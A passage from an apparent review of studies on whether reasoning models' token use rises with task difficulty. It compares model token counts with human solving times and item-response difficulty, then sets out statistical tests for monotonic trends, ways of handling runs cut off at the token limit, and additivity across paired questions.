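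In their replies, de Varda and colleagues argued that the correlation is an empirical regularity that needs explaining even if people and models work differently. One of them had already told the McGovern Institute, where they work, that the models' reasoning "often contains errors or some nonsensical bits" even when the answer is right.

Dujmović's and Hu's objections matter more for claims about human-like thinking than for monotonicity, which concerns only how much a model writes. A learned habit of writing more on harder questions would also satisfy monotonicity. Vankov and colleagues' experiment with the effort setting is hard to interpret, because Hu and Wang found that the setting barely changed the number of tokens, especially on arithmetic. If the same was true in Vankov and colleagues' experiment, there was no reason for accuracy to change. The small change in tokens also weakens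 Hu and Wang's finding that the correlation with human time is equally strong at every setting.

Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder sums, such as sums of two numbers and of three, or sums without and with carrying. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, but only about 16 of these are separate, because they include three effort settings that hardly differ. Carrying is the most useful case because it makes a sum harder without making it longer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more when a sum in numerals required carrying, and people took significantly longer on such sums.

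Arthur controlled for prompt length on story questions and found correlations between tokens and human time of 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model prompted to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. That was not significantly lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so the study doesn't clearly show that DeepSeek-R1 follows human time more closely. Rank correlations gave nearly the same values, which Arthur described as "confirming that the relationships are monotonic". Similar Pearson and Spearman values suggest that a few extreme points aren't driving the result, but they can't confirm monotonicity, because a correlation of 0.55 leaves room for many reversals.

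In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) tested judgements with no right answer by showing 1,854 people and six models pairs of invented social media posts and asking which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Some pairs were harder by design because both posts contained the same slur, so offensive language didn't distinguish them. People took 31% longer on these pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

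For single decisions, human time and tokens correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions by the combination of offensive language in the two posts, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. There are 28 combinations, so each average covers nearly 1,000 decisions. Both results can come from the same data. Suppose the averages correlate at 0.9, and the combination accounts for 6% of the variation in people's times and 60% of the variation in tokens. If nothing else links the two, the correlation for single decisions is 0.9 × √(0.06 × 0.60), or about 0.17. The high correlation shows that models and people respond to the same broad feature of the task, but not that a long response identifies a particular decision that a person would find hard.

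*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of the pattern in questions that used invented Italian words. In one experiment, people saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning. In the other, they matched an invented word to one of two real ones. Each experiment had 50 questions, which DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini answered under two prompts. The eight resulting correlations between the models' token counts and the time people took ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only the highest was significant (p = 0.046). If there were no real effect, at least one of eight independent tests would be significant about a third of the time.

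This is weaker evidence against the pattern than it may seem, because a test with 50 questions misses a true correlation of 0.3 about 44% of the time. The models also seem to have done the task differently from people. When both options were invented words, neither reasoning model agreed with people significantly more often than chance. If a model doesn't use the cues that people use, there is no reason to expect the same questions to be hard for it.

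Visual puzzles fall in between. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed data on 400 puzzles from H-ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The Spearman correlation between tokens and human time was between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.

The share of pairs that people and a model put in the same order shows how far these results are from monotonicity. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, for example after taking logarithms, a Pearson correlation of *r* gives a share of ½ + arcsin(r)/π. Guessing would give 50%. The calculation for the visual puzzles first converts their Spearman values to Pearson ones.

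| What people and models did | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven reasoning tasks, average within a task | 0.57 | 69% |
| Story questions, adjusted for length | 0.23 to 0.55 | 57% to 69% |
| Visual puzzles | 0.16 to 0.30 | 55% to 60% |
| Hate speech decisions, one at a time | 0.15 to 0.19 | 55% to 56% |
| Hate speech decisions, averaged by combination | 0.85 to 0.93 | 82% to 88% |
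| Invented words | −0.10 to 0.28 | 47% to 59% |

Except in the averaged decisions, people and models order roughly three in ten pairs or more differently. Noise in both measures must cause some of the disagreement. Still, these studies support only the claim that compute tends to rise with difficulty.

### Difficulty estimated from scores

Item response theory estimates difficulty from a table of who scored what. It places test takers and questions on a single scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

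1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. The method doesn't rate a question as easy just because only strong models attempted it, which a plain failure rate would do.

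*GIM*, the benchmark of 820 questions that combine several kinds of thinking, estimates each question's difficulty, *b*, with a method that allows partial credit. The estimates come almost entirely from the scores of 52 combinations of model and thinking level. The average number of tokens per question grows roughly exponentially with *b*.

Whether token use rises "exponentially" depends on the scale used for difficulty. Suppose tokens double with every 3 points of difficulty *b*, from 2,000 to 4,000 to 8,000. With *a* = 1, each 3-point increase also multiplies a model's odds of failure by about 20. Token use then grows exponentially with *b*, but much more slowly than in proportion to the odds of failure. Neither scale is more correct, so the result in *GIM* supports a rise in token use with difficulty but not a particular shape for that rise.

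The ranking is also least certain at the hard end. About 5% of the questions have a difficulty above 10, while the strongest model's ability is about 1.6. Every model fails the questions with a difficulty above about 5, so the scores give little evidence of which of these is hardest. A decline in compute would be most likely in this range. The averages also combine different sets of models, since models that can't read images skip the questions with images.

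Another problem is that the difficulty estimates and the token counts come from the same models. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens whenever it is right and 10,000 whenever it is wrong, whatever the question. It averages 5,500 tokens on a question it fails 10% of the time and 9,500 on one it fails 90% of the time. Average compute then rises perfectly with the failure rate, but only because wrong answers are longer. To check for this in practice, researchers have to analyze right and wrong answers separately.

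### Between questions and within one

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues did this in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), using 90 competition mathematics problems and 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Each of four models answered every question 20 times. For each model, the researchers split the questions into three equal groups by how often that model got them right. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens, in thousands.

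| Model | Mathematics: easy, medium, hard | Science: easy, medium, hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 5.7, 14.6, 16.6 | 2.5, 6.6, 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 5.3, 13.3, 15.7 | 3.4, 6.8, 7.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4, 15.6, 22.3 | 5.3, 9.7, 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 670B | 13.0, 15.5, 28.4 | 8.1, 11.4, 17.9 |

For every model, compute rises from each difficulty group to the next, and the hardest group uses up to 2.9 times as much as the easiest. The true rise is probably larger, because the averages exclude attempts still unfinished at about 32,800 tokens, which are probably more common on hard questions.

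Failed attempts explain only part of this rise. In mathematics, Nemotron's right answers averaged 5,300 tokens on easy questions and 12,400 on hard ones, and its wrong answers averaged 11,100 and 16,800. Its overall average rose from 5,700 tokens to 16,600. These averages imply that about 93% of its attempts on easy questions were right, compared with about 5% on hard ones. If right and wrong answers had both stayed as long as they were on easy questions, the higher failure rate alone would have raised the overall average to about 10,800 tokens, which is a little under half of the actual rise. This estimate is rough because so few attempts on easy questions failed.

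But among attempts at the same question, the shorter ones were more often right. Hassid and colleagues compared the shortest and longest of each model's 20 attempts at each question. In mathematics, Nemotron got 63% of the questions right with its shortest attempts and 29% with its longest, while the full DeepSeek-R1 got 83% and 59%. The shortest attempts did better than the longest for all four models on all four tests, although they didn't always do better than a random attempt.

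These findings are compatible. A hard question may need more steps, which makes every attempt at it longer. Among attempts at the same question, one that makes a mistake may run longer and still fail. Monotonicity depends on the averages for different questions, so only differences between questions bear on it directly.

Pooling all the attempts mixes the two comparisons and can even reverse the sign, as in this invented example with 100 people attempting each question.

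| | Right answers | Average time when right | Average time when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question | 90 of 100 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Hard question | 20 of 100 | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 41 seconds | 56 seconds |

Correct answers took people longer than wrong ones on each question, but took less time in the pooled data, because most of them came from the easy question. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

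In Wang's analysis of people's attempts at the H-ARC puzzles, successful attempts typically lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. Pooling attempts across puzzles nearly cancelled this difference but did not reverse it, because the puzzles that more people solved took less time.

For the models, failed attempts were about 26% longer than successful ones on the same puzzle, which agrees with Hassid and colleagues. The comparison is less direct because each model answered each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models on the same puzzle, after adjusting for how much each model usually writes. The result was similar on a set of questions about everyday physical and social situations. On a relational reasoning task, when Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both, but each model made only five to eight errors.

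Wang suggests that people sometimes stop when further work no longer seems worthwhile, while models carry on. This can make human time a misleading measure of difficulty, because a puzzle that most people give up on after a minute will look easier than one that most people solve in two. On H-ARC, the puzzles that most people failed still took longer on average, so giving up did not reverse the overall relationship between time and difficulty, but it may have weakened it.

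Within a question, longer attempts are sometimes more accurate, up to a point. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* grouped attempts by length and found several competition problems on which accuracy rose with length to a peak, then fell. Accuracy followed the same pattern when the model multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. With up to 6 digits the model was always right, and with more than 12 it was almost always wrong, however long the attempt. A single correlation between length and success would not show this peak.

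### Evidence from different subjects

The best evidence from science is the GPQA-Diamond result, because experts wrote the questions without using an adjustable parameter to set their difficulty. All four models wrote more on the questions they failed more often. Unlike in mathematics, wrong answers in the hardest group were not longer than right ones. However, the questions were grouped by how often each model failed them, so the result doesn't show whether a model writes more on questions that are hard for students or scientists.

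In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 answered real exam-style questions about oral and facial surgery in a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 seconds when it was wrong. This hints that the model uses more compute on harder questions, but response time also depends on how busy OpenAI's servers are. The comparison also pools all the questions, so it can't separate the effect of a harder question from that of a failed attempt.

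*SCoRE* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on common-sense questions in everyday language, at three levels of difficulty. One question gives a few clues about which animals live in four zoo enclosures and asks which animal is in the first. Response length tracked difficulty more closely for reasoning models than for standard ones. However, a program generated the questions from scenarios and rules, and a formula set their difficulty, so they are closer to the constructed questions in LoRe-Mono than to questions that people ask.

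*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) used three tests of reasoning about what other people believe or intend. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex test and least clearly on the simplest. This resembles the pattern in mathematics, but the analysis pools questions within each test, so the long responses could come from harder questions, failed attempts or both.

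For questions about images, the relationship between answer length and accuracy depends on what makes the question hard. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), wrong answers were generally longer than right ones on tests that mainly require reasoning, but length and accuracy had no clear relationship on tests that mainly require seeing what is in the picture. A question can be hard for a model because it misreads the picture, even if the question doesn't need more written steps.

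The evidence is thinnest for real programming. The code questions in LoRe-Mono only require tracing a short program. *GIM* includes 118 problems labelled as coding but fits one token curve to all subjects together. Contest problems would allow a much better test because sites such as Codeforces rate each one by how well human contestants did on it. Until researchers compare token counts with those ratings, or with the time programmers need for real software tasks, we won't know whether the pattern extends to programming.

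## How should a test of monotonicity be designed and reported?

Contest ratings would put programming problems in order of difficulty, but a researcher also has to choose the range of difficulty, the number of runs, how to treat runs that hit the token limit, and a statistic that fits the claim. It's best to make these choices before seeing any results. In the earlier example where compute rises for 20 levels and then falls for ten, ρ is 1 if the researcher tests only the first 20 levels and −1 if they test only the last ten.

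### Before the first run

The difficulty measure should not depend on whether the tested model succeeds. Zhang and colleagues meet this condition because they define complexity by solution length instead of failure rates. Contest ratings and human solving times meet it too. If only models' failure rates are available, a researcher can calculate each question's difficulty from models other than the one under test. That reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because models with similar training data tend to fail on similar questions.

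It also helps to check, before testing any model, that the measure separates the questions. Verma required the solver to hit at least ten times as many conflicts on a typical expander formula as on a typical ladder formula. Only the two largest of six size groups met this criterion. The plan hadn't specified how many groups had to meet it, so Verma published all six ratios and did not declare a pass.

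The range of difficulty should start with questions the model nearly always solves and continue well past the point where its accuracy collapses, which can be found with a pilot on separate questions. Five levels beyond the collapse seems a sensible minimum, since four are too few for a rank correlation to reach significance.

A single range of problem sizes may not suit every model. Laber and colleagues gave all five of their models the same 12 sizes, from 2 to 500. If accuracy on addition decays from 100% toward zero at the rates they estimated, the smallest model would solve about 2% of problems with 100 numbers, so most of the range lies past its collapse. The largest model would still solve about 25% of problems with 500 numbers, so the range ends before its collapse.

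The number of runs should depend on the smallest fall that would matter. Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of 400 tokens, and the researcher wants to detect a fall of 200 tokens between two levels. With *K* runs at each level, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 400 × √(2/K). With eight runs per level, the standard error is 200 tokens, as large as the fall. With 72, it is 67 tokens, and an ordinary two-sided test would detect the fall about 85% of the time. If ten templates all have the same fall, about seven runs per template at each level would be enough to detect it in their average.

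### Runs that hit the token limit

When the token limit cuts off a response, its token count is only a lower bound on what the model would have written. Two common ways of handling these capped runs can mislead. In an invented example, four runs at an easier level take 12, 14, 16 and 18 thousand tokens. Four runs at a harder level would take 12, 15, 24 and 30 thousand, but the limit is 20 thousand.

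| Treatment of capped runs | Easier level, average | Harder level, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 15,000 | 20,250 |
| Count them as 20,000 | 15,000 | 16,750 |
| Leave them out | 15,000 | 13,500 |

Counting capped runs at the limit makes the rise look too small, and leaving them out turns it into a fall.

The treatment of capped runs made a large difference in Verma's study. For random formulas with no solution and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the correlation between solver conflicts and tokens was −0.51 with capped runs counted at the limit and −0.02 with them excluded. Verma reported neither figure as the result and described the data as *censored*, meaning that some values are known only to lie beyond a limit.

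It can be hard to tell which runs hit the limit. In Verma's first test, the company running the model flagged no responses as cut off, although some had reached the limit. Verma therefore counted any response that used at least 95% of the limit as capped, which applied to 45 of the 171 responses. The registered plan relied on the flag and did not include this rule.

If every question has the same token limit, a researcher can rank single runs without guessing any lengths. Runs that hit the limit are longer than all finished runs, so they rank above them and tie with each other. A question's median length is also unaffected if fewer than half of its runs hit the limit, which means up to three out of eight.

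Bounds on ρ show how much the missing lengths could change it. Suppose compute rises over the first 25 of 30 levels and every run at the last five levels hits the limit. Those five levels hold the top five ranks in an unknown order, so ρ lies between 0.991 and 1. Even within this narrow range, compute could have kept rising over the last five levels or fallen at every step. Only a higher limit can show which happened, so a report should give the share of capped runs at every level.

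### One correlation for each template

Averaging over templates before ranking can hide templates where compute falls as difficulty rises, so it's better to calculate ρ for each template. The report can then give the median, the lowest value and the number of negative values in each domain, alongside any pooled figure.

Noise will usually make the correlation for a single template lower than the pooled correlation. To judge whether a value such as 0.80 suggests that compute sometimes falls as problems get harder, a researcher can simulate a model whose compute never falls, add the measured amount of noise, and see which values of ρ result. If 0.80 is typical of the simulations, it is not evidence of a fall.

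A plot should accompany the correlations, showing token counts in their original units with accuracy plotted underneath. Zhang and colleagues plot the average for each domain with a shaded band for the standard deviation across its ten templates. A band for the standard error of the average would be about a third as wide, since the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √10. Faint lines for the ten templates would be more informative than a band, which doesn't show whether one template's token count falls across the whole range of difficulty.

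### What ten templates can support

The 300 averages from ten templates with 30 levels each are not independent. If a template's wording suggests a shortcut, the model may write less at all the higher levels of that template. The earlier p-value of 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B in language uses the 30 levels of the averaged curve as the sample, so it doesn't reflect how much the result might change with ten other language templates.

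A *cluster bootstrap* takes this into account by resampling whole templates:

1. Draw ten templates at random from the ten in the domain, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the levels and runs of each drawn template together.
3. Recalculate the statistic, such as the average ρ.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

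Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, apply the same principle to groups of stocks. They resample whole periods, each with the returns of all the groups, because those returns tend to move together.

Suppose nine templates in a domain have a ρ of 0.95 and the tenth has −0.50. The average is 0.805, and a bootstrap over templates gives a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.95. A correlation of 0.805 from 300 independent points would have a much narrower interval, from about 0.76 to 0.84. The bootstrap interval is wide because the tenth template is absent from about 35% of the resamples and appears two or more times in about 26%. Even this interval may be a little too narrow, since the bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty with so few templates.

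A sign test is simpler and counts only how many templates have a positive ρ. If each of ten templates were equally likely to have a positive or negative ρ, all ten would have the same sign with a probability of 2/1,024, or 0.002. A nine-to-one split has a two-sided p-value of 0.02, and an eight-to-two split has 0.11. So a domain with ten templates can show a significant tendency to rise only if ρ is positive for at least nine of them. Verma had a similar problem when shuffling five formulas 15 times each. Accuracy fell on all five for one model, but the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five formulas is 0.0625, however many shuffled versions there are.

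Even if ρ is positive for all ten templates tested, up to 26% of possible templates in the domain could have a negative ρ (with 95% confidence), assuming the ten are a random sample. With 40 out of 40, the limit is about 7%. Adding templates therefore helps more than adding levels when the claim is about a whole domain.

### Trend tests

Kendall's τ (tau) is the number of pairs of levels in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Since monotonicity is a claim about every pair, τ is easier to interpret than ρ. The rise-and-fall curve has 435 pairs, with 335 in the right order and 100 in the wrong order, so τ = 235/435 = 0.54.

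| Compute over 30 levels | Pairs in the wrong order | τ | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring levels swap places throughout | 15 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Rises to level 25, then falls but stays above level 24 | 15 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Rises to level 29, then is lowest at level 30 | 29 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Rises to level 20, then falls for ten levels | 100 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Like ρ, τ ignores the size of a fall. It also gives the same value for 15 scattered swaps as for a steady decline over the last five steps. Its p-values are more reliable than ρ's in small samples, at least with suitable software. StatsDirect's *Kendall's Rank Correlation* describes an exact calculation for up to 1,000 observations without ties. *Extending the Mann-Kendall test to allow for measurement uncertainty* (Nikolakopoulos, Cator and Janssen, 2021) modifies a trend test based on τ so that differences too small to be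 meaningful count as partial ties. This would suit token counts, where a gap of 20 tokens between two averages may mean nothing.

The Jonckheere-Terpstra test uses individual runs instead of averages. For each pair of difficulty levels, it compares every run at the lower level with every run at the higher one and gives a point when the higher-level run has more tokens. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/JonckheereTrendTest* gives half a point for a tie. If the lower level has runs of 400, 500 and 700 tokens and the higher has runs of 500, 800 and 900, the score is 3 + 2.5 + 2 = 7.5 out of 9. The test adds up the scores for all pairs of levels and checks whether the total is higher than chance would produce.

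Terpstra (1952), in *The Asymptotic Normality and Consistency of Kendall's Test Against Trend*, uses a definition of an upward trend from the statistician H. B. Mann:

Σ (2P(xᵢ < xⱼ) − 1) > 0, summed over all pairs of levels with i < j

Here P(xᵢ < xⱼ) is the probability that a run at level *i* is shorter than one at the harder level *j*. Without noise, each pair adds 1 if it is in the right order and subtracts 1 if it is in the wrong order. The rise-and-fall curve scores 335 − 100 = 235, so it has an upward trend by this definition, although compute falls over its last ten steps.

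The Jonckheere-Terpstra test assumes independent samples at each level, which doesn't hold when the same templates appear at every level. Page's test avoids this problem by ranking the levels within each template and combining the ranks. Its result depends only on the average of the templates' Spearman correlations. With ten templates and 30 levels, an average ρ of about 0.10 is already significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test, so a significant result may reflect only a very weak tendency to rise.

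Kevin Stadler's 2017 tutorial *The Page test is not a trend test* demonstrates this with simulated data. Each data set had four series of ten levels. The first three levels had the lowest ranks, in random order, the fourth had the highest, and the ranks fell at each later level. Page's test found a significant increase in 99.9% of 1,000 data sets, although six of the nine steps went down. Page's original paper stated the hypothesis as a strict order of all the levels, but later textbooks corrected this, because one rise with no change elsewhere also satisfies the hypothesis.

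### Looking for a fall

*Isotonic regression* finds the curve that never falls and has the smallest sum of squared differences from the data. The usual algorithm works from the easiest level to the hardest, and when an average is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their mean. If that mean is lower than the average before it, the algorithm merges that average too, and continues backwards until nothing falls. For Model A, with averages of 300, 700, 600, 1,100 and 1,400 tokens, it replaces 700 and 600 with 650 and leaves the rest unchanged.

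For the rise-and-fall curve, the best non-decreasing fit follows the data up to level 16, where compute is 1,600 tokens, and then stays flat. It explains 86% of the variance, compared with 54% for a straight line. However, the fit is 400 tokens too low at level 20 and 550 too high at level 30, so a reader who saw only the 86% could easily mistake it for support for monotonicity.

Whether the remaining 14% matters depends on the noise. The squared differences between the curve and the fit add up to 1,225,000. If single runs vary by 400 tokens and the model's compute never falls, noise would typically add no more than about 600,000 to this sum for averages of eight runs, and about 75,000 for averages of 64. With 64 runs, the misfit is far too large to be noise.

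A test by the economist Frank Wolak turns this comparison into a p-value. *Monotonicity in asset returns* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) explains that the null hypothesis is that the relationship never falls, and that the test rejects this if the data lie too far from the best non-decreasing fit. The test can therefore refute monotonicity but not confirm it. With few runs and noisy averages, it may fail to reject monotonicity for almost any model.

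Many researchers look for a rise and fall by fitting a quadratic curve, which is risky because a quadratic can turn downward where the data don't. For example, the best quadratic fit to the logarithms of the numbers 1 to 30 peaks near 26 and then declines, although the logarithm never falls. According to *Two Lines*, the 2018 paper in which Uri Simonsohn proposed an alternative, the quadratic method has a false-positive rate of 100% in some scenarios.

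His alternative is to fit one straight line to the lower levels and another to the higher ones. The relationship rises and then falls if the first slope is positive, the second is negative, and both are significant. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) sets the breakpoint with a "Robin Hood" procedure, which shifts it to strengthen the weaker line and weaken the stronger one. The *twolines* function runs the test. According to its documentation, it fits a smooth curve, finds the curve's highest or lowest interior point, adjusts the breakpoint from there, and then estimates the two slopes.

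On the rise-and-fall curve, the slope is +100 tokens per level up to level 20 and −100 from level 21 on. If the errors in the averages have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, the standard errors of the slopes are about 12 and 33, so the test would usually detect the fall. It can do so because it fits one line to all ten levels of the decline. No single downward step would be significant, because the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of 424 tokens.

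The two lines must not be forced to meet at the breakpoint, because each slope should depend only on the difficulty levels on its side. The test also needs "robust" standard errors, which allow the noise to vary between levels. A reader of Simonsohn's article found an example with uneven noise where ordinary standard errors gave false positives about 20% of the time. Noise is probably uneven in most reasoning data, because token counts tend to vary more between runs when the runs are longer.

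The two-lines test can easily miss a short decline at the end of the range. Suppose compute falls by 100 tokens per level over only the last five levels. With the same noise, the estimated slope there has a standard error of about 95 tokens per level, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that compute kept rising.

The bootstrap lets a researcher define a fall more freely. *Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (2009) resampled data on staff turnover and company performance and counted how many resamples gave an inverted U. The paper uses quadratic curves, but the same counting works for any definition of a fall. For example, a researcher could report the share of resamples in which average compute ends at least 10% below its peak. The rise-and-fall curve ends 950 tokens, or 48%, below its peak.

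### Requiring the data to show a rise

Patton and Timmermann wanted a test that supports a monotonic relationship only when the data provide strong evidence for it. Their example was whether average returns rise across groups of stocks ordered by risk. Applied to compute, the test works like this:

1. Subtract each level's average from the next one's, and divide each difference by its standard error.
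2. Take the smallest of these values. Compute rises throughout only if even the smallest true difference is above zero.
3. Resample the data many times, after shifting it so that there is no true difference between any two levels, and find the smallest value each time.
4. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the smallest value is larger than the one in the real data.

They also propose adding up the upward steps and the downward steps separately to show how far the data rise and fall. For the rise-and-fall curve, the totals are 1,900 tokens up and 950 down.

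Romano and Wolf found a serious flaw in the main test, which assumes monotonicity and checks only its direction. The null hypothesis is that the relationship is flat or falling everywhere, and the alternative is that it rises everywhere. A curve that rises at some steps and not at others fits neither.

The flaw can produce false confirmations. If nothing changes across 30 levels, the smallest of 29 noisy differences will almost always be well below zero, so the test sets a very low threshold. If the differences are uncorrelated, the test would count a smallest value of about −1.3 standard errors as significant evidence of a rise. A curve with 28 steep rises and one flat step would pass about 90% of the time. In Romano and Wolf's simulations with ten steps, one of them flat, the test wrongly confirmed a strict rise up to about 70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

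The most cautious of their replacements requires every step to be significantly positive, which in large samples means each difference must be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. The test needs no correction for the number of steps, because a curve with a flat or falling step passes only if that step looks like a significant rise by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. The rise-and-fall curve would almost never pass.

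The disadvantage is that confirming a real rise takes a lot of data. Suppose compute rises by 100 tokens at each of 29 steps and single runs have a standard deviation of 400 tokens. An 80% chance of confirming the rise would require about 530 runs per level, or nearly 16,000 in all. If the researcher tests only levels 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29, compute rises by 700 tokens per step, and eight runs per level, or 40 in all, are enough. But a test of those five levels can't detect a dip between them, so it makes sense to plot all 30 levels as well.

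A model that spends 500 tokens on every question would never pass a test for strictly rising compute, although its compute never falls. Romano and Wolf say it isn't clear how to set up a test that would confirm the weaker property, that compute never falls. A practical substitute is to choose a margin in advance, such as 5% of the average token count, and test whether compute at each level is significantly higher than compute at every easier level minus that margin. A pass would support the claim that compute never falls by more than the margin, which is probably all that most users need.

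### Testing for proportion

To test whether compute rises in proportion to difficulty, researchers can estimate how token counts grow as a power of problem size, as Laber and colleagues did. A power of 1 means proportional growth. In most studies, researchers can estimate the power as the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of token count against the logarithm of problem size.

A fixed introduction can make proportional growth look slower than it is. If a model writes a 300-token introduction and then 100 tokens per step, its total rises from 400 tokens at one step to 3,300 at 30, which corresponds to a power of about 0.62 rather than 1. Fitting a straight line to the original counts separates the 300 from the 100 per step. The researcher can then check whether the points bend away from the line, and whether the introduction becomes small compared with the total, as the compute law requires.

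Each of the three claims about compute needs a different statistic.

| Claim | Suitable statistic | Result that counts against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute tends to rise | ρ or τ for each template, with a cluster bootstrap interval for the average | An interval that lies at or below zero |
| Compute never falls | The misfit of the best non-decreasing curve, compared with the noise; to confirm the claim, Romano and Wolf's test or a version with a margin | A fall too large to be noise |
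| Compute rises in proportion | A straight line or a power fitted to the token counts | A clear bend in the line, or a power far from 1 after allowing for an introduction |

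## Does a monotonic pattern mean that compute is well spent?

A model can write more on every harder question and still waste most of its tokens. *CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Training for the first used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and rewarded only correct answers. For the second, the CODA version, the reward also depended on response length. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on six mathematics tests.

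| | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, accuracy | 92.9% | 92.5% | 87.8% | 72.2% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| GRPO, tokens | 812 | 825 | 2,270 | 5,022 | 8,077 | 7,389 |
| CODA, accuracy | 92.9% | 92.5% | 87.6% | 72.5% | 29.6% | 22.9% |
| CODA, tokens | 203 | 311 | 1,700 | 4,159 | 8,023 | 7,275 |

Across the six tests, failure rate and token count have a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for both versions, because only the two AIME tests are out of order. But the GRPO version writes four times as much on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, with no gain in accuracy. The correlation doesn't reflect this waste, because removing it would leave the order of the tests unchanged. It also can't show whether a model uses too few tokens, since a model that always stopped at half the tokens it needed could still have a correlation of 1.

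### Asking two questions together

Zhang and colleagues' second test, LoRe-Compo, uses the token counts themselves. It checks whether the counts for independent questions add up, a property called compositionality. The test uses 250 pairs of MATH500 questions from different subjects. Each model answered each question in a pair separately, then both in a single prompt that began "Answer the following questions in order".

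The score is the normalised mean absolute deviation, or nMAD:

nMAD = average of |C(both) − (C(first) + C(second))| / average of (C(first) + C(second))

C is the average number of reasoning tokens over eight runs, and both averages in the formula are taken over the 250 pairs. A perfectly additive model would score 0. If a model writes 4,000 tokens on each question alone and 5,200 on the two together, the deviation is 2,800 out of 8,000, or 0.35.

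The 11 models had nMAD scores between 0.322 (Phi-4-mini) and 0.528 (DeepSeek-R1-1.5B). Thinkless-1.5B and AdaptThink-7B did no better than Phi-4-mini, although both were trained to control length. Three models were also tested on a version with common-sense questions and scored about 0.48. nMAD uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show the direction of the deviation. Plots of the MATH500 pairs do show it. For most pairs, models used fewer tokens to answer the two questions together than to answer them separately.

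Noise explains only part of this. Suppose a perfectly additive model averages 3,000 tokens on every question, with a standard deviation of 1,200 between single runs. With eight runs, noise alone would give an nMAD of about 0.11. The limit of 20,480 tokens could also contribute, because two questions in one prompt have to share it.

The deviation can be large. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B averaged 2,177 tokens on the cookie question and 3,547 on the polynomial question, but only 732 on the two together, where its accuracy fell to 25%. In the response that Zhang and colleagues print, the model counts the cookie assortments correctly and chooses the right method for the polynomial, which requires adding 11 numbers. But it adds them in one go and gets −1 instead of −10.

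### Is it wrong to write less on a pair?

A model might reasonably use fewer tokens on two questions in one prompt than on the same two asked separately, since it only has to start once and may explore less. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording caused the shortfall by trying two longer sets of instructions and by giving single questions the same layout as the pairs. nMAD changed by at most 0.007 for Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-7B, and ranged from 0.478 to 0.535 for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. They also argue that handling two tasks at once should add tokens, which would make the true shortfall larger than the measured one.

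Given these checks, wording is unlikely to have caused the shortfall in tokens, at least for those three models, but it may affect accuracy more. Liu and colleagues reused the 250 pairs with four DeepSeek models. The models' average success rate on the second question was 36.2% when the prompt left out the first question and 57.2% when it included an answer to the first question. The two questions are unrelated and the prompts also gave different instructions, so the answer itself may not have helped.

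The checks also don't show whether the model was writing too much on single questions. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, found good evidence that models do. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 questions from 13 benchmarks, one at a time and in batches. Compared with questions asked one at a time, batches of 15 cut the average reasoning per question from 2,950 tokens to 710, while average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. Accuracy rose partly because a model sometimes used up its budget on a single question without answering. The questions in each batch also came from the same benchmark, so a method that worked on one could help with the next.

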